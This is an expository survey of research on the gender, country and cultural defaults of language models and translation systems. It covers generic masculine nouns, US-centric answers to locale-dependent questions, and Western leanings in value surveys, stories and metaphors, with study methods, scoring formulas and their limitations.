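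The generic masculine complicates this, because *der Tierarzt* can also mean a vet of any gender. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, measured how often six models use such forms in French, as in *Un athlète doit s'entrainer régulièrement* ("An athlete must train regularly"). They sent the models 10,000 everyday requests that contained no generic masculine, and 27.6% of the replies used one. Many of the other replies didn't mention people. Among all the replies that did, roughly 70 to 75% contained a generic masculine, and texts by French speakers had similar rates. When the request used the form, 78.6% of the replies did too. The models largely follow ordinary French usage here, and the user's wording strongly affects their replies.

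A masculine noun is therefore weaker evidence of a male default than "he" in an English story. How much weaker depends on how readers interpret the noun. In the study *Welche Geschlechtsvorstellungen erzeugen nicht-referenzielle (generische) Maskulina?*, participants used first names to fill gaps in German sentences with masculine nouns. They were more likely to think of women when the noun was plural or the role stereotypically female, and tended to read a singular *Programmierer* (computer programmer) as a man. Icelandic is an extreme case. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a count in which 381 of 394 job titles were masculine. Speakers use these titles for women too, so a masculine title in Icelandic is almost no evidence of a male default.

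A German noun that is clearly feminine calls for the pronoun *sie* ("she"). *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested whether models follow this rule or default to *er* ("he"). Its German test sentences describe people in 60 occupations, such as "The vet said that ___ does not work at weekends", with the person's gender marked on the article and noun. A model's answer was whichever of four pronouns it gave the highest probability: *er*, *sie*, or the newer gender-neutral *xier* and *en*.

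All seven models almost always matched *er* to masculine nouns and *sie* to feminine ones. The test became harder when Mewes and colleagues introduced the vet with a pronoun and then added up to five sentences about someone else who used a different one. Averaged over all versions, the models were right 66.5% of the time for *er* and 63.2% for *sie*, which is not a statistically significant difference. Most mistakes repeated the other person's pronoun. An earlier English version of the test had found significantly different results for "he" and "she". Mewes and colleagues think the models do better in German because the noun keeps repeating the gender.

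Some errors depended on the job. Models tended to switch to a masculine pronoun for hairdressers and chefs, and to a feminine one for cashiers and stockbrokers. This pattern only partly matches the usual stereotypes, and it varied between models and even between grammatical cases of the same pronoun.

GRUFF supplies the noun, so it can't show whether a model would choose *Tierarzt* or *Tierärztin*. The team also didn't test chatbots writing freely. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) found a stronger male preference in another German model, which favoured masculine references in a follow-up sentence however the first sentence was worded, though gender-inclusive wording made feminine and neutral references more likely. GRUFF repeats the gendered noun just before the gap, which may be why its results are more even.

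*An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (Giachino, Rondina and colleagues, 2025) used Italian job titles that are the same for women and men, so the nouns did not indicate gender. The researchers adapted the English test in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. One prompt, in translation, began with "Manager and assistant talked on the phone because he was late", followed by a question about who was late. The researchers wrote five such situations for each of three pairs of jobs, with both pronouns and both word orders. They sent each of the 60 prompts 30 times to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave 3,600 answers in total. The table shows how often each model chose the senior person.

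| Senior role (junior role) | GPT-4o mini, "he" | GPT-4o mini, "she" | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager (assistant) | 94% | 3% | 69% | 0% |
| School principal (teacher) | 32% | 7% | 36% | 0% |
| Chef (sous-chef) | 62% | 11% | 54% | 7% |

In the models' answers, "he" could refer to either person, but "she" nearly always referred to the junior one. The prompts called for a short answer, which made the models less likely to point out the ambiguity. The sample was also small, at three pairs of jobs, and both models date from 2024.

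### Translation

Finnish *hän* and Turkish *o* can each mean "he" or "she". An English translation has to add a gender or use neutral wording, such as "they" or the "one" used in the reference translations in *Translate With Care* (2025). Translation software has often produced the gender that fits a stereotype. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) shows Google Translate rendering the Hungarian sentences *Ő szép* and *Ő okos*, which don't specify gender, as "She is beautiful" and "He is clever".

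Translating English into languages with gendered job titles creates the same difficulty. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) studied it with 9,805 short English texts that mention workers without revealing their gender. The texts cover all 436 occupations in an international classification. Six systems, including Google Translate and Claude 3.5, translated them into French and Greek, and the researchers used a language model to find each job title and its gender.

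The team's score compares the share of masculine forms over many texts with a reference distribution:

masculine score = (masculine share − reference share) / reference share

On a scale where 0 means half the forms are masculine and 1 means all of them are, Google Translate scored 0.92 in French, or 96% masculine forms. Across the six systems and two languages, the masculine share ranged from 79% to more than 98%. These figures exclude translations that kept the gender open, which made up less than 15% of cases on average.

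The systems also tended to give each job a fixed gender. On average, 293 of the 436 occupations had the same gender in every text. Midwives and nurses were mostly feminine, while judges and miners were masculine. Visual artists and secondary-school teachers were also masculine, although people do not strongly associate these jobs with either gender. In French, Claude 3.5 used masculine forms 93% of the time for jobs without a stereotype and just under 40% of the time for stereotypically female ones. The genders did not always match the labour market. Most systems made secretaries masculine in over 80% of French texts, although more than 90% of secretaries in France in 2023 were women.

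Some of these masculine forms may be generic. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues acknowledge that people also use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender. They did not compare the systems with human translators. But grammar alone can't explain the results, because a system that used the masculine purely as a neutral form would also use it for nurses.

Newer models still default to masculine forms. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tested 15 systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on translation from Basque, which has neither grammatical gender nor gendered pronouns. The systems translated 1,827 sentences about workers into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics, but the average score for housekeepers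 in Spanish was 23.4, equivalent to about 85% masculine. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine.

Training can weaken the male default without removing it. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and TowerBase used masculine forms about 85% of the time when the source text did not indicate gender. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow instructions, used feminine forms about 25% of the time. Some commercial translation services avoid the choice by offering both forms.

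### Non-binary people

A model can avoid "he" and "she" without writing about non-binary people. In the animal stories, the models used "they" for a single character only twice in 23,800 attempts, while about 3% of the stories people wrote did so. The models' usual neutral pronoun was "it", which few people would want used for them.

*Gender trouble in language models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) examined how 16 models from several families, including GPT, Llama and Mistral, associate words for gender with other words. When the models predicted a person's gender, they mostly chose "man" or "woman" and rarely "nonbinary" or "transgender". Some gave "nonbinary" or "genderqueer" a lower probability than the irrelevant word "windscreen". Larger models often tied gender more rigidly to biological sex.

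The German test suggests that models can use at least one newer pronoun but rarely use it unprompted. When the noun was gender-neutral and no pronoun had appeared, the models in GRUFF almost never chose *xier* or *en*. Once an earlier sentence had used *xier* for the person, they repeated it correctly 66.7% of the time, about as often as *er*. They did much worse with *en*, at 23.5%. In French, Doyen and Todirascu found that none of their six models used a newer pronoun such as *iel* except to explain what it means.

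Results in one language may not apply to another. In *Gender Representation in Large Language Models*, Urman, Domahidi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 open models in six languages, with "nonbinary" as a possible answer. The qualities the models associated with non-binary people varied substantially between languages.

Many tests of male defaults would not detect an improvement for non-binary people. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues counted only masculine and feminine forms, partly because labour statistics usually have no other category. The image audit recorded only whether the person was a man, so a generator that drew more non-binary people would get the same score as one that drew more women.

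## Which country models assume when none is named

The emergency number is 911 in the United States and Mexico but 112 in Spain, so a chatbot can't give the right one without knowing or assuming a country, and many default to the United States. Researchers in Poland noticed this when they tested how chatbots respond to a person in a mental-health crisis. According to Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis*, most of the bots gave American numbers when the user had not stated a location, and only just over half gave the right number once the user had. The magazine Scienceline reports that 18 of the 23 chatbots that suggested emergency care first gave numbers for another country.

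Larger tests show the same tendency to give American answers in many languages. But many of these answers appear in a list with the correct local one, and the strength of the tendency depends on whether the model may give several answers or only one.

### The LocQA test

Mor-Lan and colleagues built LocQA, a test set of 44 questions whose answers differ between countries. The questions ask, for example, what kind of electric plug households use, whether drivers may turn right on a red light, and when the fiscal year starts. Bilingual annotators translated each question into 12 languages, then found the answer for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language. This gave 49 locales, each a country paired with a language, and 2,156 question-answer pairs. Spanish has the most locales, with 20, while Hebrew, Hindi, Italian and Japanese have one each. The United States, Canada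 and Switzerland each appear under two languages.

The translators had to avoid hinting at a particular country. In Hebrew, for instance, they used a general word for "parliament", because *Knesset* would have pointed to Israel. The answer key allows for questions that have no answer in some countries, such as who the first president was in a country that has never had one.

The team sent each question, with no instructions or context, to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash then identified which countries' answers each reply presented as correct. Its labels matched those of human checkers in 92% of 80 sampled cases.

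To allow for American answers that are also correct locally, such as Indonesia's drinking age of 21, the US-bias score subtracts the overlap:

US bias = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the percentage of questions for which the model's reply includes the American answer. The expected share is the fraction of the language's locales in which the American answer is also right according to the answer key, averaged over all the questions. If 911 were the right number in 8 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, that question would contribute 40%. A model that picked one of the language's locales at random and answered correctly for it would score zero on average. The team calculates the score separately for each of the 11 languages other than English and averages the results, so each language counts equally.

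Across all models, 50% of replies contained the American answer, compared with an expected 26%, so the average US bias was 24 percentage points. It ranged from about zero for Falcon 3, an open model, to 42 points for xAI's Grok 4. Some of that range arises because models that answered more often had higher bias scores. The judge found no answer that matched the key in 18% of replies, and this figure varied from 5% to 51% between models. The ranking of the models stayed similar when the team excluded those replies.

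The bias also varied by topic. It was 30 points for questions about the state and the country, such as the currency or the number of seats in parliament, but 5 points for law and 7 for leisure and culture. The last two topics had few questions each.

### What the American answers look like

Mor-Lan and colleagues sort the replies into five types. The names in brackets are theirs.

| What the model does | Example | Share of replies |
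|---|---|---|
| Replaces the local answer with the American one (erasure) | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, it gives the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Adds the American answer to the correct local one (intrusion) | Asked in Korean for "my international phone code", it lists the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan | 17.5% |
| Chooses an answer that is right in the US and only some of the language's other locales (selection) | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, it gives 911, which is wrong in Spain | 8.7% |
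| Uses the US as a point of comparison (framing) | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, it describes Spanish and then compares it with English | 1.4% |
| Gives an American answer that is also right locally (valid overlap) | Asked in Indonesian for the drinking age, it says 21 | About 16% |

The figure for valid overlap is what the other four types leave of the 50%.

The most common type of bias is also one of the mildest. A Korean user who gets a labelled list of phone codes can use the right one and ignore the rest, but a French user who gets the date of the American constitution has been misled. The framing example is weak evidence of a lean towards the United States because it compares two languages rather than two countries. A bias of 24 points therefore doesn't mean that 24% of users get an answer for the wrong country.

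### Countries that share a language

Models also favour some countries over others within a language. For each country, Mor-Lan and colleagues count the questions for which a model's reply contains that country's answer. An answer that several countries share counts for all of them. They then compare the result with the answer key:

regional score = country's share of matches in the replies / country's share of matches in the key

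A score above 1 means the model overrepresents the country. If a country should account for 5% of the matches but accounts for 4%, its score is 0.8. A model's overall regional bias is the average distance of these scores from 1.

In Spanish, the models overrepresented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and underrepresented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

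Countries with ten times as many speakers scored 0.19 higher on average, and the number of speakers explained 41% of the variation between countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues describe the models as "demographic probability engines", but the number of speakers leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

Whether this is unfair depends on the reference distribution. The regional score is 1 when every country comes up equally often, so by this measure Honduras should come up about as often as Mexico. If countries were instead weighted by their number of speakers, one with ten times as many speakers as its neighbour should come up far more often. By that standard, the models name small countries too often.

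### Instruction tuning and longer lists

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training in which a base model learns from example answers to follow requests. To measure its effect, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open base models with their tuned versions. Base models don't reliably answer a question on its own, so the team first gave both versions three solved examples that didn't depend on a country, such as "What is 2+2?"

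In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias than the base model. Larger models had a higher bias than smaller ones, both before and after tuning. Regional bias tended to fall with tuning.

Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning increases US bias because tuned models list more answers. A base model tends to give one country's answer, while a tuned model is more likely to give several, and the extra answer is often the American one. The models whose lists grew most also had the largest increases in US bias, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between longer lists and lower regional bias was weaker, at 0.47, and not statistically significant.

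Part of this result comes from the scoring, which counts a reply as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it. A longer list can therefore raise the score but never lower it. Which countries the models list still matters, because a list of France, Belgium and Haiti would raise the score only if one of them shared the American answer. But a developer could lower the score by training a model to give shorter answers, without making it better at working out which country the user means.

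### When the prompt supplies the country

Naming the country removes most, but not all, of the difficulty. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated their test with prompts such as "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. They also made fewer errors overall, so they didn't necessarily give more wrong American answers.

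*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether a model uses the country it is given. It asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" twice, with a different country each time, and checked whether the model preferred the right answer both times. This is a stricter test than a single question, which a model can pass by always giving the same country's answer.

The researchers also trained small models from scratch on news articles, with or without a label giving each article's web address, country and continent. Among the models with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the one trained with labels switched correctly in 24.1% of 1,700 pairs, and the one trained without them in 21.4%. The labels helped a little, but both models failed on most pairs even though the prompt supplied the country. Leading models are far larger, so these rates are weak evidence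 of how they would perform.

### Tax, benefits and other legal questions

A wrong guess about the country can matter more when the question concerns taxes or rights at work. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested chatbots on topics like these with 60 short prompts, including "Unemployment insurance and its coverage" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and wrote each prompt in English and Chinese.

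Four American models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) answered the prompts. Each model answered under three conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. The models had no system prompt in the first condition, a request for a direct and concise answer in the second, and a demand for a single best answer in the third. The 60 prompts, seven models, two languages and three conditions produced 2,520 replies.

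A bilingual annotator read every reply without knowing which model had written it, and recorded which country's rules the reply mainly described. A second person independently labelled 150 replies and agreed with the first on 125. Wang and Suresh chose human annotators because a language model acting as judge might be biased by its own assumptions about countries.

The table shows the results for all seven models together, without a system prompt and with the demand for a single answer.

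| Language and condition | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country or region | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, free answer | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| English, single answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, free answer | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Chinese, single answer | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

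When the models could answer freely in English, they usually compared several countries or stayed general. When they had to give one answer, the share of replies that described American rules tripled. In Chinese, about half of the replies described Chinese rules whether or not the models had to give one answer, and requiring one mostly turned comparisons into general explanations. Asking for a direct and concise answer hardly changed the share of English replies that described American rules (25%), but it led to fewer comparisons and more general explanations. In Chinese, it lowered the share that described Chinese rules to 45%.

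The 74.5% figure shows which country the models choose when pressed to pick one, not how often an ordinary user would get an answer that covers only the United States. The free answers are a better guide to that, although the prompts are short phrases rather than questions from real users. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 9% of answers to real English questions on a wider range of topics default to the United States, or 13% with web search on.

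The language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. All seven models described Chinese rules more often in Chinese and American rules more often in English, in all three conditions. When the Chinese models had to give a single answer in English, 81% of their replies described American rules, compared with 70% for the American models.

The study can't show why this happens. Wang and Suresh suggest a possible cause, that English training text often discusses American institutions, but they could not separate its effect from those of post-training, the wording of the translations, or hidden instructions that a company adds to its chatbot. They also did not study users, so they don't know how often people notice an answer for the wrong country or act on it. They cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that applied American rules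 to Canadian taxpayers. Such mistakes therefore do reach people, but the report doesn't establish how common they are.

### Currencies and units

Even when a question names a country, a model may have to choose a currency or unit. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for facts about named countries without specifying a unit. For GDP per person, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time.

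The models' use of dollars for GDP is weak evidence of an American default, because economists and international bodies usually report GDP in dollars. For other units, the models mostly followed the country in the question. They priced food by the kilogram in countries that use kilograms and by the pound in the United States. They gave all distances between German, Russian, Chinese and Japanese cities in kilometres, and 73% of those between American cities in miles.

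The preference for dollars reduced accuracy when the user wanted another currency. On a scale where 100 means a perfect estimate, the larger models averaged 75 when they gave GDP in dollars and about 21 when they had to use other currencies. Asking in the local language did not solve this. When the prompt was in Korean, Llama 3.3 70B was still 38 points less accurate in won than in dollars. The larger models almost closed the gap when Bui and colleagues told them to explain their working, which usually meant starting from the dollar figure and converting it, but these longer replies cost about 300% more.

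A model's defaults don't always match a single country. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, showed models pictures, such as one of a thermometer, and asked for the temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. When asked to guess the user's country without any clues, the models mostly declined, but when they did name a country, it was most often the United States. Yet the same models mostly answered in metric units, which most Americans don't use for everyday measurements. Prices were the exception, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave all of them in dollars.

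### Is the language a fair clue?

One objection to these studies is that the language of a question is good evidence of which country the user means. Someone who asks about taxes in Japanese probably pays them in Japan, and a chatbot that ignored this would be less useful.

The objection supports LocQA's criticism of the models, because a model that gives an American answer to a question in Korean has failed to use the language as a clue. But it counts against part of Wang and Suresh's audit, which treats answering a question in Chinese with Chinese law as a risk, even though that answer would be right for many users.

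A question's language is a stronger clue to the country it concerns when the language is Japanese or Italian than when it is French, Spanish or English, which many countries share. Wang and Suresh are concerned about people who live outside the country their language suggests, such as immigrants and international students. A Chinese student in Germany who asks in Chinese about health insurance needs the German rules, and may be less able than a local to spot an answer based on the wrong country's rules. Researchers can't tell how often language misleads models without knowing which countries people's questions are about, which neither study measured.

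Models can also identify a user's country from clues without using that country's units and currency. Miao and colleagues added hints to their conversations, such as a phone number in the French format or a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. With one hint, the best models identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two, almost always, but they chose the matching units and currency much less often. In a small test with translated conversations, the language alone made the country easy to identify, but the gap remained. Telling the models to work out the user's country before answering mostly closed the gap for the larger models.

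Wang and Suresh propose that chatbots treat language as only a weak clue to the user's country. A chatbot should answer for any place the user names. If the user names none and the rules differ between countries, it should ask for the location, briefly compare several countries, or state at the start which country its answer covers. They acknowledge that frequent questions would be tiresome, particularly for newcomers who don't know the official terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read. They did not test these options with users. Stating the country is probably the least burdensome option, because opening with "In the United States" adds only four words for an American reader, and a Canadian reader would know to ask again.

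## Cultural defaults in stories, values and figures of speech

A chatbot that gives a user in Spain 911 as the emergency number has made a mistake, but stories, opinions and metaphors have no correct answer to check against. Researchers therefore look for patterns over many outputs, such as stories set mostly in lighthouses, and compare them with novels, surveys of people, or what the model writes for a named country. The clearest result comes from surveys, where most models' answers to questions about values in English lean towards those of people in Western countries. The evidence from stories and metaphors is more mixed.

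### The lighthouse keeper

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* analyzed 20,000 stories written by four small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers gave each model five prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Just over half of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, 48.1% a keeper and 26.5% someone called Elias. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The 11 also include the names Mara and Elara and jobs such as clockmaker, baker and librarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

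The name "Elias" is about 900 times more common in the models' stories than in a collection of 2,700 recent English-language novels, and it is also rare on the web, so this pattern did not come from copying ordinary fiction.

The researchers counted words without sorting the settings by country, so the study shows how alike the stories are but not which country they default to. A lighthouse, for example, could be on almost any coast. The recurring jobs suggest idyllic, pre-modern village life, unlike life in the United States today.

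### One plot for 236 nationalities

In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) tested whether a model trained largely on American text would use American plots in stories for other nationalities. They asked GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities, such as a "potential Norwegian story" or a "potential Angolan story", and 50 more with no nationality specified, for a total of 11,850.

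In the typical American story, a woman returns from the big city to her small hometown and learns that a developer or a drought threatens it. She organises a community event that revives the town, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, the village lies by a fjord or a mountain, and a forest spirit delivers the warning. In one story for Ghana, smartphones have made young people forget their traditions, so the protagonist organises a festival and teaches everyone the old dances. Even in the Palestinian stories, some of which include soldiers and forced displacement, the characters respond with murals, tree planting and festivals.

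Rettberg and Wigers compare this plot to the American Hallmark channel's television films. They cite a newspaper analysis of 424 of these films, in which 40% of the protagonists returned to the small town where they grew up. The best-known Norwegian folktales have almost the opposite plot. The hero, Askeladden, leaves home, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half the kingdom, and never thinks of going back.

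The resemblance makes an American source plausible, but the study can't confirm one. Rettberg and Wigers closely read the stories for four nationalities and sampled many others, but they had no matching set of stories written by people for comparison. They also ask whether their prompt caused the similarity, which seems possible because asking for a "Norwegian story" invites folklore and heritage. The 50 stories with no nationality specified would have tested for a default most directly, but the paper doesn't analyse them.

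### Characters who become white and middle class

Professional writers have noticed models adding race and class to their characters. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing app that a team mostly from Google DeepMind built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports feedback from 42 writers, performers, producers and academics. One writer had deliberately left out the characters' background, but "people were white and middle class". Another had described a character in gender-neutral terms and got "a 40 something white male". A third asked for a Muslim character, and the app supplied a generic Muslim name and changed nothing else.

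Some participants also objected to the app's idea of a plot. An academic explained that Aristotle's *Poetics* stresses cause and effect, while the classical Indian treatise *Nāṭya Shāstra* approaches plot much more through emotion.

These comments show that the defaults exist, but not how often they occur. The team found participants through personal contacts, many of them in Britain or the United States, and did not count the characters. The app also adds its own instructions, partly based on Western storytelling handbooks, to the writer's request, so the model may not be the only source of the defaults. The middle-aged man contrasts with the surplus of women in short stories about workers, perhaps because the tasks differed.

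### Placing a model on a map of values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics for about four decades. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to map the world's values on two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in politics.

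Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, explain how to add a model to the map. They ask the model the ten questions, including how happy it is on a scale from 1 to 4, and allow only an answer from the scale. They then convert each answer so that questions with different scales are comparable:

standard score = (model's answer − people's average answer) / standard deviation of people's answers

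A statistical method called principal component analysis has already found two weighted sums of the ten scores that capture much of the variation between people. The same weights turn the model's scores into two coordinates, x and y. The model's distance from a country is the length of a straight line between them:

distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

The best-known use of this method is *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2024), in which Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from those of people in African and Islamic countries. Eren and colleagues found a similar lean in five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

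*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models, four of them Chinese. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side. That side is half of the map, so this result is less specific than finding that the models are close to Britain or Sweden.

The models' exact positions on the map are unreliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad made the instructions friendly or combative instead of neutral, Mistral 7B moved 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer that question or the one about abortion, although such questions do much to separate countries on the map.

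For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a measure of noise:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. The "signal" here is how much the models differ from one another, so a high ratio is a reason not to rank them by how Western they are. It is much weaker evidence against a shared Western lean.

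### American and Chinese models

A model's values don't necessarily match those of the country where its developer is based. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which produces six scores for qualities such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. They then compared each model with China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States by adding up the differences between the model's six scores and each country's.

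Five of the eight models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest of all, at 52 points away, or an average of less than nine per score. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was far from all six countries. The comparison included only two Western countries, so a model that was closest to the United States might have been even closer to Canada or the Netherlands.

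*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compares six models with the United States and China, using prompts in English and Chinese that named one of the two countries or neither. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Two DeepSeek models were closer to the United States in every condition, even when the prompt was in Chinese and named China. GPT-4.1, an American model, came within 89 points of China when the prompt was in Chinese and named neither country.

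On legal questions, by contrast, Wang and Suresh found that DeepSeek's model, like the other six, described Chinese rules more often when asked in Chinese. The language of a question can apparently affect which country's laws a model describes without affecting which country's values it expresses.

These distances also varied between Luther and Brown's two papers, although the survey was the same apart from small changes in wording and in the number of repetitions. In English with no country named, one paper placed DeepSeek V3 97 points from the United States and DeepSeek V3.1 52 points away. In the other paper, the distances were 69 and 76 points, so the order of the two models reversed.

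### Naming a country in the prompt

Naming a country usually brings a model's answers closer to that country's, but rarely all the way. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), naming the country helped for 71 to 81% of countries with the later models that Tao and colleagues tested. Eren and colleagues put a line such as "You are a citizen of Jordan" before each question. This reduced the average distance from the named country from 2.2–3.2 map units, depending on the model, to 1.0–2.0. Software that searched for better wording reduced the distance further for four of the five models. It moved one model 4.3 units closer to Jordan but only 0.1 closer to the United States, which was much nearer to begin with.

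When Luther and Brown told their eight models to answer as French people, the total distance from France rose by 14%, and every model ended up closer to the United States than to France. Over all six countries, however, naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to it, while Llama 3.1 moved further away.

The wording of the instruction matters too. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and measured the gap between each answer and the answers people gave. The table shows how much of the original gap each prompt closed, calculated from their averages:

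share of gap closed = (gap before − gap after) / gap before

The "gap before" comes from asking the question in English without naming a country. A negative figure means the model's answers moved away from those of the people surveyed.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the local language, names no country | −1% | −3% | 3% | −11% |
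| States that the user is from the country | 2% | 6% | 10% | −2% |
| Tells the model to answer as someone from the country | 9% | 6% | 16% | 6% |
| Asks how someone from the country would answer | 21% | 6% | 20% | 11% |

No prompt could have closed the gap completely, because the models gave a single answer where people gave a range. Three of the four models did best when they were asked to predict someone else's answer, while changing only the language had little effect or widened the gap. The prompts helped most on questions about religion, gender roles and work, and much less on questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

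The second row is closest to the case of a chatbot that knows where its user lives. A small change in that row isn't clearly a fault, since an Egyptian who asks for a model's opinion may not want the average Egyptian's opinion.

Newer models can describe other countries' values fairly well when asked to. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to estimate what share of a country's adults would choose each answer to a survey question. For 40 countries, the estimates were generally close to the latest survey results but lagged several years behind. When the prompt also named a year, the models reproduced only part of the change over time. They rarely showed a country reversing direction, and they added change where there had been little.

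### Figures of speech

Researchers can look for cultural assumptions in a model's metaphors without asking it for opinions. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete phrases such as "Time is like ..." with a "culturally grounded metaphor". The prompts covered five concepts, and each named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no culture. They collected 20 answers for each combination, or 600 metaphors in total, all in English.

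The team converted each sentence into an embedding, like those used for single words, and averaged the 20 embeddings for each combination. They then compared distances between the averages:

lean towards the US = distance from no-culture average to other country's − distance from no-culture average to US average

The table names the closer country wherever the difference was statistically significant.

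| Concept | US or Japan | US or China | US or India | US or Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No clear difference | No clear difference | US | US |
| Death | No clear difference | US | US | US |
| Success | Japan | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Family | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Freedom | No clear difference | No clear difference | US | Brazil |

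Six of the 20 comparisons lean towards the United States, two lean away and 12 show no clear difference. Chang and colleagues call the default "frequently not neutral", but the lean is limited to some concepts. The results for time and death are the strongest. Those for success and freedom only just pass the usual 5% threshold, which about one in 20 comparisons would pass by chance.

Even the result for death may not reflect an American view of death. When the prompt named India, 17 of the 20 metaphors described a clay pot shattering and the air inside it rejoining the sky. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. A set of near-identical sentences about a clay pot will be far from most other sets. The metaphors with no culture named could therefore be closer to the American ones only because neither set repeats such a distinctive image. The repetition also shows that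 naming a culture can narrow the range of what the model writes.

### How general is the Western default?

The evidence that models lean Western in survey answers is stronger than the evidence for a "Western default" in everything they write. Eren and colleagues caution that a good match on ten multiple-choice questions may not carry over to open-ended writing or long conversations. None of the survey studies tested whether the models that gave the most Western answers also wrote the most Western stories or advice.

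Another objection is that a test which compares every answer with a list of countries will always find a closest one, even if the answer isn't typical of any country. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore used language models as judges and let them choose "no bias". They wrote 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on topics such as food, festivals and etiquette. A panel of judges with different cultural personas found no bias in 69% of GPT-4o's English answers and 77% of its Chinese ones.

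Those percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. For the same English answers from GPT-4o, one judge rated 99% unbiased and another only 10%. The direction of the bias is more informative. In one analysis of the Chinese answers, 38 to 48% leaned towards East Asia, depending on the prompting method, and 8 to 14% towards the West. So for everyday customs, the language of the question can outweigh any Western default.

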